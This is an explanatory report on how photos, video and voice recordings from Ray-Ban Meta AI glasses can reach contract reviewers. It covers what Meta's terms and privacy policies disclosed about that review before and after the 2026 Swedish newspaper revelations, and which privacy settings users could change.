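# What Meta told Ray-Ban glasses users about human review, and how it answered the 2026 revelations

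## How can footage from the glasses reach a human reviewer?

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers built into the frame. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes them with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, and the partners sell similar models under the Oakley brand. The first generation, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021 with a camera and simple voice controls. Its successors, which Meta markets as AI glasses, add an assistant called Meta AI. Wearers activate it by saying "Hey Meta" or holding a finger on the touchpad, and can then ask for music, a phone call, a photo or an answer to a question. Meta AI runs on Meta's servers, so the Meta AI app on the wearer's phone sends questions from the glasses to Meta and returns the answers. The app also pairs with the glasses, receives their photos and videos, and holds their privacy settings.

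In human review, Meta has people look at some of what arrives on its servers, mainly to improve the assistant. Annotators do much of this work. Software that interprets images often learns from scenes that a person has first watched and described, as The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* explained, and annotators supply those descriptions. The Decoder described them labelling and categorising the objects in images and videos. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, contractors also receive a portion of Meta AI's answers and rate whether each was useful or accurate.

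Until 2026, one of the companies doing this work for Meta was Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi. Sama began in 2008 as a non-profit to create technology jobs. It also used to moderate content for technology companies, but stopped after criticism and lawsuits from former employees. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish newspapers' report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

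Whether a picture can end up in front of such a worker depends first on which feature of the glasses took it.

### Photos and videos taken for the gallery

The simplest use of the glasses is as a camera. Pressing the capture button takes a photo. According to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*, pressing and holding the button starts a video that runs until the wearer presses it again, and a white light on the frame stays on while the glasses record. The wearer can also say "Hey Meta, take a photo".

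The files then stay in the glasses' memory until the wearer imports them. Meta explains the next steps in *How media storage works with AI glasses*. During the import, the Meta AI app holds a temporary copy in a cache, which clears itself soon afterwards. The files move to the phone's photo store and are removed from the glasses. The gallery in the Meta AI app is a view of that photo store, which the app opens with the user's permission.

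Nothing leaves the phone on this route, and no reviewer sees the picture. Meta (2026) answered the question of who can see gallery photos with "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." UploadVR, in an article otherwise critical of Meta, agrees that neither the company nor its subcontractors view such photos and videos, and that Meta does not train AI on them.

Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* reports that Meta said it does not use photos or videos taken by voice command for training. Meta does receive the command itself, as a sound recording and a transcript. Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* says that a reviewer might, for example, check whether the glasses "actually took a photo". A reviewer could presumably do that from the recording and the data stored with it, without opening the photo, so the two statements are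 compatible.

A gallery photo can still leave the phone later, most directly when the user gives it to Meta AI, for instance to ask a question about it. It then counts as content shared with the assistant, and contractors may review it.

Cloud processing is less visible to the user. Some features, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice, need a copy of the media on Meta's servers. Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* says the company stores the copy for 30 days and then deletes it automatically. Cloud processing is optional, but as Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* explained, once users turn it on, media uploads automatically without asking them about each picture. Deleting a file from the app's gallery also removes the cloud copy.

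Meta told Engadget that it does not use the content of users' photos and videos to train AI or target advertising, whatever the cloud setting. Annotators therefore should not see these copies. But the statement does not quite rule out human review, since people may open a file for reasons other than training. Meta's wording elsewhere is also looser. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of answers for shop staff, lists "cloud services" alongside Meta AI as places where a product's own policies apply to the media users share.

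When a user chooses to publish a photo or video on Facebook or Instagram, it falls under Meta's rules on nudity, harassment and privacy violations. Meta enforces those rules with automated systems, human reviewers and reports from other users, according to Sunglass Hut. A moderator may look at the post to decide whether it should stay up, which is different work from the annotation done by the workers in the Swedish report.

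### Questions about what the wearer sees

When a wearer looks at a shrub and asks "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", the glasses detect the wake word and record the question. Meta AI determines that the question requires an image, and the camera takes a still. The recording and image go to Meta's servers, and the wearer hears an answer. The image never appears among the photos on the wearer's phone, but Meta keeps it, and third-party contractors review and label such images to train its AI systems, Engadget reported.

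In this case, both the image and the voice recording leave the phone, and a person may see or hear them. Meta says that it "sometimes" uses contractors for this review and that it filters the data first to protect people's privacy. It has not told Engadget or UploadVR what share of frames people look at.

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (July 2025), a paper on how the glasses affect people nearby, distinguishes "active capture", meaning photos and videos saved for later, from AI features that use the camera in the moment. The distinction fits the wearer's experience, since people who ask about a shrub aren't trying to save a photo of it, but it is a poor guide to storage. Of the two kinds, Meta stores on its servers the pictures used by AI features, which the wearer never meant to keep.

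Users can now prevent this. Meta introduced an opt-out for visual data in late September 2026, according to *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) in Engadget. *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026) reports that when the switch is off, Meta neither stores the frames used for questions and Live AI nor lets people view them. The switch did not exist when the Swedish report appeared. Users could already choose whether to share Additional Data, the usage data Meta asks for during setup, but that choice did not affect whether people could view their footage because, according to Meta's help page on data sharing, it does not include photos and videos from the glasses.

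Meta has also changed how the assistant decides to use the camera. When Meta began rolling out visual questions in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before asking, which was in effect an order to take a picture. UploadVR reports that in late 2024 Meta updated the assistant to infer from the question whether it needed an image. The wearer could then simply say "Hey Meta, translate this menu", which was easier but no longer included a separate instruction to the camera.

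In April 2025, Meta emailed owners that Meta AI with camera use would always be enabled unless they turned off "Hey Meta" altogether, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). From then on, owners could not call the assistant by voice without also letting it decide to take pictures.

### Live AI and autocapture

When the wearer asks an ordinary question, the glasses capture one frame. During a live AI session, a feature Meta launched in December 2024, the assistant receives a continuous view. MacRumors' *Meta's Smart Glasses Gain Live AI and Live Translation* (2024) describes real-time conversations about what the wearer sees and lists cooking and gardening among Meta's suggested uses. According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the wearer starts a session by saying "Hey Meta, start live AI" and after that needs no wake word. Tapping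 the touchpad pauses the session and turns off the microphone and camera. Saying "Stop live AI" or tapping and holding the touchpad ends it. Meta offers the feature in the United States and Canada.

The microphone and camera run continuously between those two commands. Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* puts battery life in this mode at perhaps an hour on recent models. The light on the frame stays on for the whole session, according to Sunglass Hut.

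Meta receives and stores images from Live AI just as it does images sent with a single question, and contractors may review them. But images from a Live AI session can reveal much more. Someone asking about a shrub deliberately points the glasses at it, but twenty minutes into a Live AI session may have stopped thinking about the camera, which still captures whatever is in front of it.

Sources differ on what a reviewer would see from a Live AI session. UploadVR writes that Live AI material can include video clips. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* compares Live AI to a continuous series of low-resolution images. If the images follow each other quickly enough, they may look like video to a reviewer.

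That help page describes a similar feature, Autocapture. After the wearer starts a session, Meta AI continuously takes low-resolution images to follow what is happening. When it recognises a moment worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a goal in a football match, the glasses automatically record a video clip. The feature depends on cloud processing, so the material leaves the phone. Meta's assurance about training covers the finished clips as users' photos and videos, but it is less clear whether it also covers the low-resolution images.

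### Misactivations

A misactivation happens when the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta" in other speech or noise and start the assistant. Unlike the routes described so far, it doesn't begin with something the wearer does on purpose.

Sound is then the first thing to leave the phone. Meta states in its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) that it stores voice recordings, including background sound, even when the user started the assistant unintentionally. If Meta's systems detect the mistake, they label the recording a "false wake" and delete it within 90 days of detecting it. Otherwise, Meta may keep it for up to a year, as with other recordings, unless the user deletes it first. Trained reviewers work on stored recordings, with the pitch of the voice changed. Meta adds that reviewers are particularly helpful with interactions "that machines are likely to misinterpret", and accidental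 recordings seem to fit that description.

A false wake can also lead to a picture. Since the update of late 2024, the assistant takes a picture whenever it determines that the words it hears call for one, even if they weren't meant for it. UploadVR argues that this made unwanted pictures far more likely. Under the older system, a false wake led to a picture only if the glasses also heard "look and tell me". The voice notice covers recordings and transcripts but has no rule for pictures taken during a false wake.

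How often this happens is unknown. Engadget's writer advised owners to look through the voice log in the app, saying they would probably be surprised by the number of recordings. This is some evidence about how often the glasses record sound, but it doesn't cover images.

### What the Swedish newspapers reported

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, on an investigation into the people who review footage from the glasses. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* dates its publication to 27 February 2026. The story spread internationally in the first week of March. In India, Goreja (2026) covered it for Business Standard on 4 March in *Meta's AI glasses under scrutiny as workers flag users' private footage*, and the American technology site Ars Technica followed a day later.

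Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026), which relies on a machine translation of the Swedish report, gives the clearest account of how the Swedish report was researched. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels. Several annotated video, images or speech for Meta's AI systems, and some of those interviewed had worked on projects other than the glasses. The reporters also spoke to former Meta employees in the United States who had reportedly watched live annotation for several Meta projects. The reporters did not get to see the material the annotators handle or the area where they work.

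The figure of 30 counts everyone the reporters interviewed at Sama, and the number who had personally seen footage from the glasses must be smaller. Everything about the content of that footage rests on what workers remembered and chose to tell, and accounts of the investigation quote them without names. However, several workers independently placed in the same job described the same kinds of scene, and Meta confirmed that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, so the existence of the practice is not in dispute. The interviews can't establish how common intimate footage is, because an annotator who remembers ten intimate clips may have seen them among a thousand images or a million.

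The workers described clips of people naked, using the toilet, changing clothes and having sex. They had also seen wearers watching pornography, as well as bank cards and sensitive documents held up to the camera. *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos* (Vallance, BBC News) quotes one worker as saying, "We see everything - from living rooms to naked bodies." Some workers also read transcripts of users' conversations with Meta AI to check that the assistant had answered adequately. Meta's filter was supposed to blur faces, but the workers said it sometimes failed.

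It is easy to see how some of these scenes could reach a reviewer. A person who holds up a letter or a bank card may well be asking Meta AI to read it. People who are blind or have low vision use the glasses for such tasks, and Meta has promoted the product to them. In that case, the user takes the picture deliberately to have the sensitive content read. A single frame from a bathroom could come from the assistant activating by mistake, or from a question about something else in the room. Footage of people having sex is harder to explain, since users are unlikely to ask the assistant about it. It would have to come from a session left running or a recording that someone then shared.

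The annotators told the newspapers that there were cameras everywhere and that mobile phones were banned. Sama told the BBC that its facilities were secure, that all staff went through background checks, and that it did not comment on work for specific clients. Such measures make it harder for footage to leave the building, but the annotators still see it, and most of their complaints were about seeing it.

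### The clip from the bedside table

One clip shows how hard it is to trace footage to its source. According to Vallance, a man left his glasses on a bedside table, where they went on recording and later filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing.

A question to Meta AI does not fit the worker's account, because it captures only one frame, at the moment of asking. The worker described a sequence of events in which the man put the glasses down and the woman then appeared. An ordinary false wake does not fit for the same reason. To start continuous filming by accident, the glasses would have to detect a whole command that nobody gave, such as "start live AI", which is possible but much less likely than falsely detecting the two-word wake phrase.

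The scene could have come from an ordinary video if the wearer forgot to stop recording before taking the glasses off. But such a video is stored on the glasses and then on the phone, so it could have reached Sama only if it was also sent to Meta. The man might have shared the clip with Meta AI without watching it to the end. Or he might have had cloud processing switched on, which would have sent the clip to Meta's servers without any decision on his part. Meta says it does not train AI on material from cloud processing, so the second explanation requires either that Meta did not keep to this or that the clip went to annotators for some other purpose.

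Live AI best fits the case of the man who put his glasses down. A session keeps the camera running until the wearer stops it, the images go to Meta as a normal part of the service, and contractors may review them afterwards. The man only had to forget to end the session. Autocapture could also explain the case if the session was still open when he put the glasses down, but only if either the low-resolution images or a finished clip then went to annotators.

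It is still an inference that the clip came from Live AI. The feature works only in the United States and Canada, and the account of the clip doesn't give a country or a date. The worker may have seen a series of still images rather than ordinary video. Since the reporters never saw the clip, they could not check its length, its resolution or any label showing which feature had produced it. The light on the frame should have been on throughout, whichever feature was in use, but it is not known whether the woman saw it or knew what it meant. The only evidence that the man left the camera running by accident is the worker's interpretation of the scene, which included a guess that the woman was his wife.

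## What did Meta's terms and privacy policies say about human review?

When the Swedish newspapers published their report on 27 February 2026, four Meta documents dealt with human review of data from the glasses. The Meta Privacy Policy and the Meta AI Terms covered all of Meta's products. The Supplemental Meta Platforms Technologies Privacy Policy (the "Supplemental Policy") added rules for headsets and glasses, and the AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice covered what wearers say.

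Meta disclosed in these documents that people listen to voice recordings, and it described the arrangements in some detail. It was much less direct about pictures. The two documents on Meta's devices did not tell American wearers that a person might look at what the camera captured. Wearers could work this out only by also reading the general documents.

### From the app to the policies

A new owner pairs the glasses with the Meta AI app and decides during setup whether to share Additional Data. To find out what else Meta does with their data, owners have to read its policies. The obvious one to start with is the Supplemental Policy, which has a section on the glasses. The US edition that Meta (2025) brought into force on 21 October covers user accounts and then virtual reality headsets, with long passages on eye tracking, avatars and game statistics. The glasses come after this, under the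 heading "Meta Wearable Products", which also covers wristbands.

In that part, Meta refers readers to the Meta Privacy Policy for further purposes, and to the Meta AI Terms and a list in its online Privacy Center for the outside companies that may receive a question or a photo. The Voice Privacy Notice and a separate page of questions and answers contain more about voice. The contract with the user is in separate documents. In the Irish edition of its supplemental terms of service, last updated on 12 September 2025, Meta (2025) explains that these terms and the general Meta Terms of Service "together form an agreement" with its Irish subsidiary.

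Meta's terms and privacy policies differ by country, so an American and a European with the same glasses could find different rules for the same kind of recording. Meta's website estimates the reader's location and prompts them to confirm it.

### Manual review in the Meta Privacy Policy

Meta's *Privacy Policy* covers Facebook and Instagram as well as the glasses. In the section on how it uses information, Meta explained in a mid-2025 copy that its systems process the information automatically. In the next sentence, it added that in some cases "we also use manual review to access and review your information".

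The sentence on manual review, meaning review by people, comes just before the list of purposes for which Meta uses information, and Meta does not tie it to any one of them. The list opens with providing, personalising and improving Meta's products, and personalising includes choosing posts and ads. Meta thus gave itself very broad permission, but readers learn little about the review itself. The wording could describe an engineer who opens one file to trace a fault, or hundreds of contractors who label pictures all day.

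The same passage promises that, again in some cases, Meta removes details that identify the user, or combines or anonymises the data. It does not explain which cases, or whether Meta does this before people review anything.

Meta (2025) put a revised version of the policy into force on 16 December, which applied when the newspapers published. According to Gizmodo, Meta now specified that the data it collects from people's use of "AI at Meta" includes "Prompts that can include questions, messages, media and other information". Earlier versions had referred to conversations and related metadata. "AI at Meta" is the company's collective name for its AI products, and Gizmodo counts the AI features of the Ray-Ban glasses among them. The changes, which Meta had announced in an October press release, also allowed it to use people's interactions with its AI to personalise ads.

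In another clause, Meta says the information it uses to develop its AI includes interactions with its AI features, such as "content and messages", according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms.

By February 2026, a wearer could in principle have worked out from this policy alone that a person might see a picture sent with a question. Such a picture is media in a prompt, Meta uses prompts to develop its AI, and in some cases people review the information that Meta uses. But the wearer would have had to find and connect three passages in a policy written for all of Meta's users, and nothing in those passages would have prompted a glasses owner to try.

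### Voice and pictures in the Supplemental Policy

In the voice section of the US edition of the Supplemental Policy, Meta says it stores recordings and transcripts by default. "We use machine learning and trained reviewers to process this data," Meta writes, and it adds that it shares the information with "third party vendors and service providers" to improve its products. Wearers can delete recordings and transcripts in the app.

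The clause on pictures comes earlier, under the heading "Improve Meta Products". Meta states there that when someone uses Meta AI on the glasses, their information "may be used to improve Meta products", including the models behind the assistant. Meta gives two examples of this information, voice recordings and "Media", the policy's term for photos and videos with sound. Meta does not mention reviewers or vendors in this clause.

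Meta listed voice recordings and Media in the same sentence, but mentioned human involvement in improvement only when discussing voice. A careful reader could easily take the difference as deliberate and conclude that people review sound while only machines process pictures. The detail about voice therefore made the policy a worse guide to how Meta handled pictures, because if Meta hadn't mentioned reviewers at all, readers would have had no reason to think they worked only on sound.

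On a more generous reading, the voice section could cover photos too, though few readers would infer that from Meta's examples. The section applies whenever someone uses Meta AI on the glasses, and it covers data "related to your voice interactions" as well as the recordings and transcripts. If a wearer asks aloud about a shrub, the picture of the shrub is arguably related to that interaction. But the examples Meta gives of related data are the hardware version of the glasses and the length of the interaction.

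One other sentence, in the section on sharing, comes close to a warning. Meta writes that it may pass on the wearer's prompt, or "a photo you take to ask Meta AI a question", to third parties as described in the Meta AI Terms. This tells American wearers that a picture can leave Meta, but not why. The next sentences are about sending requests to music players and other services, so a reader would probably think of companies that help to answer the question, such as a search engine, rather than a company that employs people to look at the picture afterwards.

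The scope of the term "Media" is also unclear. Meta defines it as the photos and videos that wearers take, which the glasses then send to the app. The frame that the assistant captures to answer a question fits this definition poorly because it never appears among the wearer's photos, yet it is the kind of picture most likely to reach an annotator. Other passages show that Meta meant to include it. In one, Meta explains that Meta AI may process Media "to understand what you are looking at", but this is in the paragraph about location, where someone interested in the camera might not look. The policy does not mention Live AI by name, although it sends far more images than a single question does.

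Meta was more explicit about human review elsewhere in the same document. The part on virtual reality headsets uses the phrase "human review" for voice conversations with Meta's assistant. It also says that in Worlds, a virtual space where users meet, Meta keeps the last few minutes of sound and video in case someone wants to report abuse. "We do not review these recordings unless you submit a report," Meta writes. The part on the glasses has no equivalent rule on when Meta reviews recordings.

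### What the Voice Privacy Notice adds

The Voice Privacy Notice in force in February 2026 dates from 22 July 2025. It is the only one of the four documents with a heading on human review, "How does Meta protect my privacy during human review?" Under it, Meta describes the reviewers as vetted and trained staff who must follow strict privacy and security rules. Meta says they work on systems it controls and monitors, which are supposed to give them only the information they need for the task. It also says it changes the pitch of the voices they hear.

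These promises apply to audio recordings. Reviewers also process transcripts, but the notice includes no similar safeguard for these, such as removing names or addresses the wearer has spoken. Altering the pitch makes a speaker harder to recognise but does not change the words.

In the notice, Meta calls the reviewers "personnel", which leaves unclear who employs them. American readers had to go back to the Supplemental Policy to learn about vendors. In the Indian edition of the notice, Meta describes the team as "vetted, trained vendors and select employees", so it had no general objection to mentioning outside firms in the notice.

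Meta stated its time limits more clearly. The one-year limit on recordings also covers transcripts. Once users delete a recording and its transcript, Meta stops using them to improve its products. Deletion also removes "the data associated with that interaction". It is unclear whether this includes a picture taken to answer a wearer's question, because the notice gives the same narrow examples of related data as the Supplemental Policy.

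The following table sets out the American wording for data that wearers sent to Meta AI, as it stood in February 2026.

| Type of data | Did Meta name human review, and where? | Who reviews it? | How long does Meta keep it? | What protection did Meta promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recording | Yes, in the Supplemental Policy and the Voice Privacy Notice | "Trained reviewers"; Meta also shares the data with outside vendors | Up to one year; false wakes up to 90 days after detection | Altered pitch, vetted staff, monitored systems |
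| Transcript | Yes, in the same two documents | The same people | Up to one year | Deletion on request; no masking of the content |
| Photo | Only in general terms, in the Meta Privacy Policy and the Meta AI Terms | Not stated | No period in the Supplemental Policy or the voice notice | Only the general promise to remove identifying details "in some cases" |
| Video | As for photos | Not stated | As for photos | As for photos |

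The last two rows include no filtering of what contractors see, the protection Meta stressed most after the reports. Neither the Supplemental Policy nor the Voice Privacy Notice mentions blurring, so wearers had no written promise of filtering in the documents on their device.

### The Meta AI Terms

The Meta AI Terms, which govern the use of Meta's assistant on every product, contain the plainest statement about human review. Meta writes, "In some cases, Meta will review your interactions with AIs," including the content of conversations and messages, and "this review may be automated or manual (human)". MediaPost's *Meta Sued For Using Smart Glasses To Collect X-Rated User Content* quotes the passage, and a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline found the same words in the British edition.

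Meta's sentence makes clear that humans may review content, but it is less clear about what they review. It refers to conversations and messages, the terms people use for typed chat, and MediaPost points out that it doesn't mention video recordings. Someone who has used Meta AI on WhatsApp would understand that a stranger may read the chat. They would have to infer that a question asked through the glasses is also an interaction, and that its content includes a picture of the room.

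Other passages support that inference. *Facebook is asking to use Meta AI on photos*, a 2025 news article, notes that the terms allow Meta's AIs to "retain and use" personal information that people have shared. Meta did not define personal information there, except to say that it includes what users submit as "Prompts, Feedback, or other Content". A picture attached to a question would count as a prompt or other content. MediaPost's objection is therefore fair as a comment on clarity, but it does not show that the clause excluded video. Meta could easily argue that the clause covers everything a user sends to the assistant.

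The terms also warn users about sensitive topics, telling them not to share information that they don't want the AIs to keep and use. This advice is reasonable for someone typing, who can leave out a diagnosis or a bank balance. But when a wearer asks about a medicine bottle, the camera also captures the letter lying next to it and whoever is standing behind. During a Live AI session, the wearer would have to watch everything in view throughout. The advice is useless after a misactivation, because the wearer does not know there is anything to withhold.

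American wearers could reach these terms through a link in the Supplemental Policy. However, the link is in the sentence about sharing information with third parties, and Meta did not indicate that it leads to a statement on human review.

### The European edition

Europeans had more control over their voice recordings but even less information about pictures. The Decoder found that, at the time of the newspapers' report, Meta's European policy let it store voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent. The Decoder also reported that the assistant automatically processed speech, text, images and sometimes video in order to work, that users could not turn this processing off, and that Meta could share the data with third parties.

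Meta's (2026) Supplemental Policy for the European Economic Area, in its edition for Iceland, matches this on voice. It took effect on 5 March, six days after the newspapers' report, so it is not proof of the exact wording in February. However, six days would be a short time to redraft such a long document, so Meta had probably prepared the text beforehand. In this edition, wearers choose whether to store their voice recordings. Trained reviewers may work on the recordings, and vendors may receive them, only if the wearer chooses to store them. The assistant works either way.

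The clause on improving products lists Additional Data, fault reports about Meta's wristbands, and location data from the navigation feature, but not pictures. The sentence on sharing with third parties is also shorter in the European edition, which drops the photo that the American edition gives as an example alongside a question. Meta's list of the uses of glasses data that rest on its legitimate interests, one of the legal grounds available in Europe, includes voice recordings and transcripts but again leaves out Media.

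A European who read this edition would conclude that Meta used pictures only to answer questions. That may have been true, since the workers' accounts do not establish where the footage they saw came from. If Meta did use Europeans' pictures to improve its AI, the only notice was in the Meta Privacy Policy and the Meta AI Terms.

Two further documents exist only because of the EU's Data Act, a law on access to the data that connected devices produce. In its disclosure for the glasses, updated on 12 August 2025, Meta (2025) lists audio and text files, numbers and dates among the formats this data may take, but no image or video format. Meta uses the word "include", so the list may not be complete, and it may regard pictures as the user's own content, which it would not have to describe here. Still, a reader could not easily tell from the list that the camera is central to the device.

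In the corresponding disclosure for the Meta AI app, Meta says it decides case by case how long to keep the data, based on what it needs for its products, its legal obligations, or the protection of its own or others' interests. Meta had committed to a one-year retention period for voice data.

### What Meta had told journalists since 2024

In 2024, Meta spokesman Emil Vazquez wrote to TechCrunch that pictures and videos shared with Meta AI "may be used to improve it". This applied wherever the glasses could answer questions about what the wearer sees, then only the United States and Canada. According to TipRanks, which relayed the TechCrunch story, he cited the Privacy Policy as the basis for this. PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice recorded* reported that Meta would train its models on pictures analysed by the assistant, and on voice commands unless the user opted out.

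The statement supports Meta in one respect, since anyone who followed the technology press would have known before 2026 that pictures were used for training. It shares the phrase "may be used to improve" with the American clause on Media, and Meta does not explain in either place how the improvement is done. People who know how such systems learn would assume that somebody labels the pictures, but most buyers of the glasses do not know how the systems learn.

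In April 2025, Meta emailed owners about the change to the camera settings. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) reports that Meta also began to store voice recordings without an opt-out. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that photos and videos stay on the phone, and that Meta does not use them for training unless the user shares them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product.

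Meta uses the word "share" to mean more than choosing a photo and sending it to somebody. Wearers also share a picture when they ask a question and the assistant automatically takes one to answer it. They do not choose that picture, and they never see it afterwards. The Privacy Policy of December 2025 uses the same word for information that people "share with or send to AI at Meta". Meta's 2025 assurance is literally true, but a wearer could mistakenly think it covers everything the glasses capture except photos they deliberately post or send.

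### What the documents left out

None of the passages on human review names a company that does it. The policies refer to the firms that employ reviewers only as vendors and service providers. Meta offered a list of third parties in its Privacy Center, but in connection with the questions and photos it passes on. Sama's name would have meant little to most wearers, but it would have allowed journalists and worried customers to find out how the company worked and what former employees had alleged about it.

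The Supplemental Policy and the Voice Privacy Notice do not name any country where reviewers work. The Meta Privacy Policy has a general section on transferring information, so readers could expect data to cross borders. But that section covers all of Meta's data, and wearers would not learn from it that a reviewer in Nairobi might watch footage from their home.

Meta also didn't say how much it reviews. "In some cases" could mean one interaction in a million or one in ten, and wearers might reasonably feel differently about the two. The amount of labelling changes from one project to the next, so Meta couldn't put a permanent figure in a policy, but it could have given an order of magnitude or described how it selects the material. Selecting difficult cases would expose some people to much more risk than a random sample, which spreads a small risk across everyone. The Voice Privacy Notice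 mentions interactions "that machines are likely to misinterpret", which suggests that Meta was particularly interested in difficult cases, at least for voice.

The gap with the most serious consequences concerns the accidental pictures that UploadVR warned about. Meta acknowledged accidental voice activations in both documents about its devices and had a procedure for them. It had published no label like "false wake" for accidental pictures and no deadline for deleting them. The policies don't make clear whether the picture is deleted along with the voice recording if Meta's systems recognise the mistake. Meta could easily have extended the voice rule to pictures, with the same 90-day period.

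### Was this adequate notice?

Meta has a real case, because the documents were public and had been in force for months, and in two of them Meta had written that people review data from its users generally. The American Supplemental Policy said that Media may be used to improve products, and the December 2025 Privacy Policy used the word "media" in its description of prompts. TechRadar's report on the investigation noted that the privacy policy "does warn that your glasses share images and videos with the company". General wording also has a practical advantage, since Meta AI runs on phones and websites as well as glasses, and a single set of terms is easier to keep consistent than a separate text for each device.

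This refutes the claim that Meta hid human review altogether. Anyone who had read the Meta AI Terms and thought about what an interaction with a camera includes would have had little reason to be surprised by the revelations in February 2026.

However, the warning that TechRadar mentions is about Meta's computers receiving the picture, which people already know happens because the assistant could not answer otherwise. In 2026, people were troubled that a person might look at it. For pictures, Meta disclosed that possibility only in documents that are not specifically about the glasses.

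According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses' Intimate Footages Reviewed by Actual Humans in Kenya*, the plaintiffs who sued Meta in March 2026 describe the sentence on human review as buried deep in the fine print. Its placement is easier to defend than the different treatment of voice and pictures within one document. Every privacy policy is fine print, and the section on voice is perfectly clear even though it is in the same fine print. Meta could have covered pictures just by adding the word "Media" to its existing sentence about trained reviewers and vendors.

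Even attentive readers may have misunderstood the policies. Fortune (2026) said the workers had access to footage from users "who opt into data sharing for AI training purposes". The American policy has an opt-in for Additional Data but none for Media, which Meta may use as soon as someone asks the assistant a question. The journalist may have confused the two because Meta covers both in the same paragraph. When the BBC asked about the disclosure, Meta sent a link to its supplemental terms of service without identifying the sections on review by contractors, according to MyJoyOnline's reprint.

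One of the workers in Nairobi told the Swedish newspapers, speaking of the people in the clips, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," as quoted by Fortune. The worker was guessing about strangers, and may have meant that they had forgotten the camera rather than that they had never heard of reviewers. Still, the guess is consistent with Meta's policies, since someone who knew only the sections about the glasses would have had no reason to think that other people would watch the recordings.

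Meta did write the missing statement in 2026, in answers it supplied for staff at Sunglass Hut. The question is whether moderators review what the glasses capture, "including private moments". Meta replies, "We sometimes use contractors to review data," and explains that this happens when users share content with Meta AI. The answer still depends on the word "share", but it connects contractors, the glasses and private moments in a few lines.

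On balance, Meta gave adequate notice that people review voice recordings, but poor notice that they review pictures. It is less certain how much a better clause would have changed. Most buyers never open a privacy policy, so an extra word in the Supplemental Policy would have reached mainly journalists, regulators and a few cautious customers. A short message in the app before the wearer's first question about a picture would have reached nearly everyone, but it would have helped only people who meant to use the camera. Someone whose glasses misheard a word in the bathroom could have read all four documents and still not known that the assistant might take a picture there, or what Meta would do with it.

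## What could users refuse or switch off?

In February 2026, Americans who used Meta AI on the glasses could not refuse human review of what they sent to it. Some privacy settings in the Meta AI app kept data off Meta's servers, but no setting let a wearer ask the assistant a question and keep the recording or picture from reviewers. Anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding review had to stop using the assistant. Europeans could keep reviewers away from their voice recordings, though their control over transcripts and pictures was less clear.

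### Additional Data

During setup, the app asks new owners whether they want to share Additional Data. Examples on Meta's help page include how people use the glasses, how well the device performs, and what users write in bug reports. The answer applies to every device paired with the app, and owners can change it later under "Glasses privacy".

If users refuse to share Additional Data, Meta may not use it to develop products or personalise the experience. Meta still collects Essential Data, which includes battery and Bluetooth status, crashes, and signs of possible abuse. The two categories overlap. Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* says that turning Additional Data off stops Meta from learning how often people use their glasses. But Meta also lists "when and how often you use the devices" under Essential Data, as something it needs for finding faults.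 Refusing therefore limits what Meta may do with usage data more than what it receives.

None of this affected human review of footage, since the choice did not cover photos and videos.

### Cloud processing

Cloud processing is off by default. The first time an owner turns it on, the app explains the feature and asks for confirmation. Owners who leave it off keep their gallery files on the phone but give up features such as autocapture.

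Turning off the cloud setting keeps gallery files on the user's device, but pictures taken for Meta AI still go to Meta's servers. Android Central's statement that turning it off "keeps everything on your device" is therefore too broad.

MacRumors wrote in April 2025 that Meta could use the cloud copies for AI training, but Meta later told Engadget that it does not. The American Supplemental Policy fits Meta's answer better. In it, Meta describes cloud processing as a way "to support additional photo and video features", and the clause on improving products mentions Meta AI and Additional Data but not cloud processing. However, the policy contains no express promise to keep these files out of training.

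Users can remove a cloud copy early by deleting the file from the app's gallery, but according to Meta, this also deletes it from the phone's photo app. To keep the picture, they must either copy it elsewhere first or wait 30 days for Meta to delete the cloud copy.

### The email of 29 April 2025

American owners once had more choice. Citing TechCrunch, PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice* reported that users could opt out of having their voice recordings used for training when they set up a Meta AI account. Meta ended this in an email to owners on 29 April 2025, which MacRumors reproduced: "The option to disable voice recordings storage is no longer available." Owners could still delete recordings afterwards.

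The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default* describes a change to Meta's American privacy policy. Meta said the change would make Meta AI easier to use and improve the product.

Meta ran similar services without keeping the recordings, so ease of use is a weak explanation for removing the switch. In its American voice notice, Meta tells owners of newer glasses that it stores recordings by default, but it lets owners of the first-generation Ray-Ban Stories turn storage off. If they do, Meta deletes each recording as soon as it has processed the command, and no reviewer hears it. In India, Meta offered separate switches for recordings and transcripts. Those two examples concern simpler voice controls, but Meta also let people who used Meta AI itself on Quest headsets choose whether to have their recordings stored.

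Meta's notices give the better explanation, which is that stored recordings help it improve speech recognition across accents and dialects. An opt-out reduces the number of recordings it can use. PetaPixel, drawing on The Verge, linked the change to competition in generative AI and noted that Amazon had recently made a similar change to its Echo speakers.

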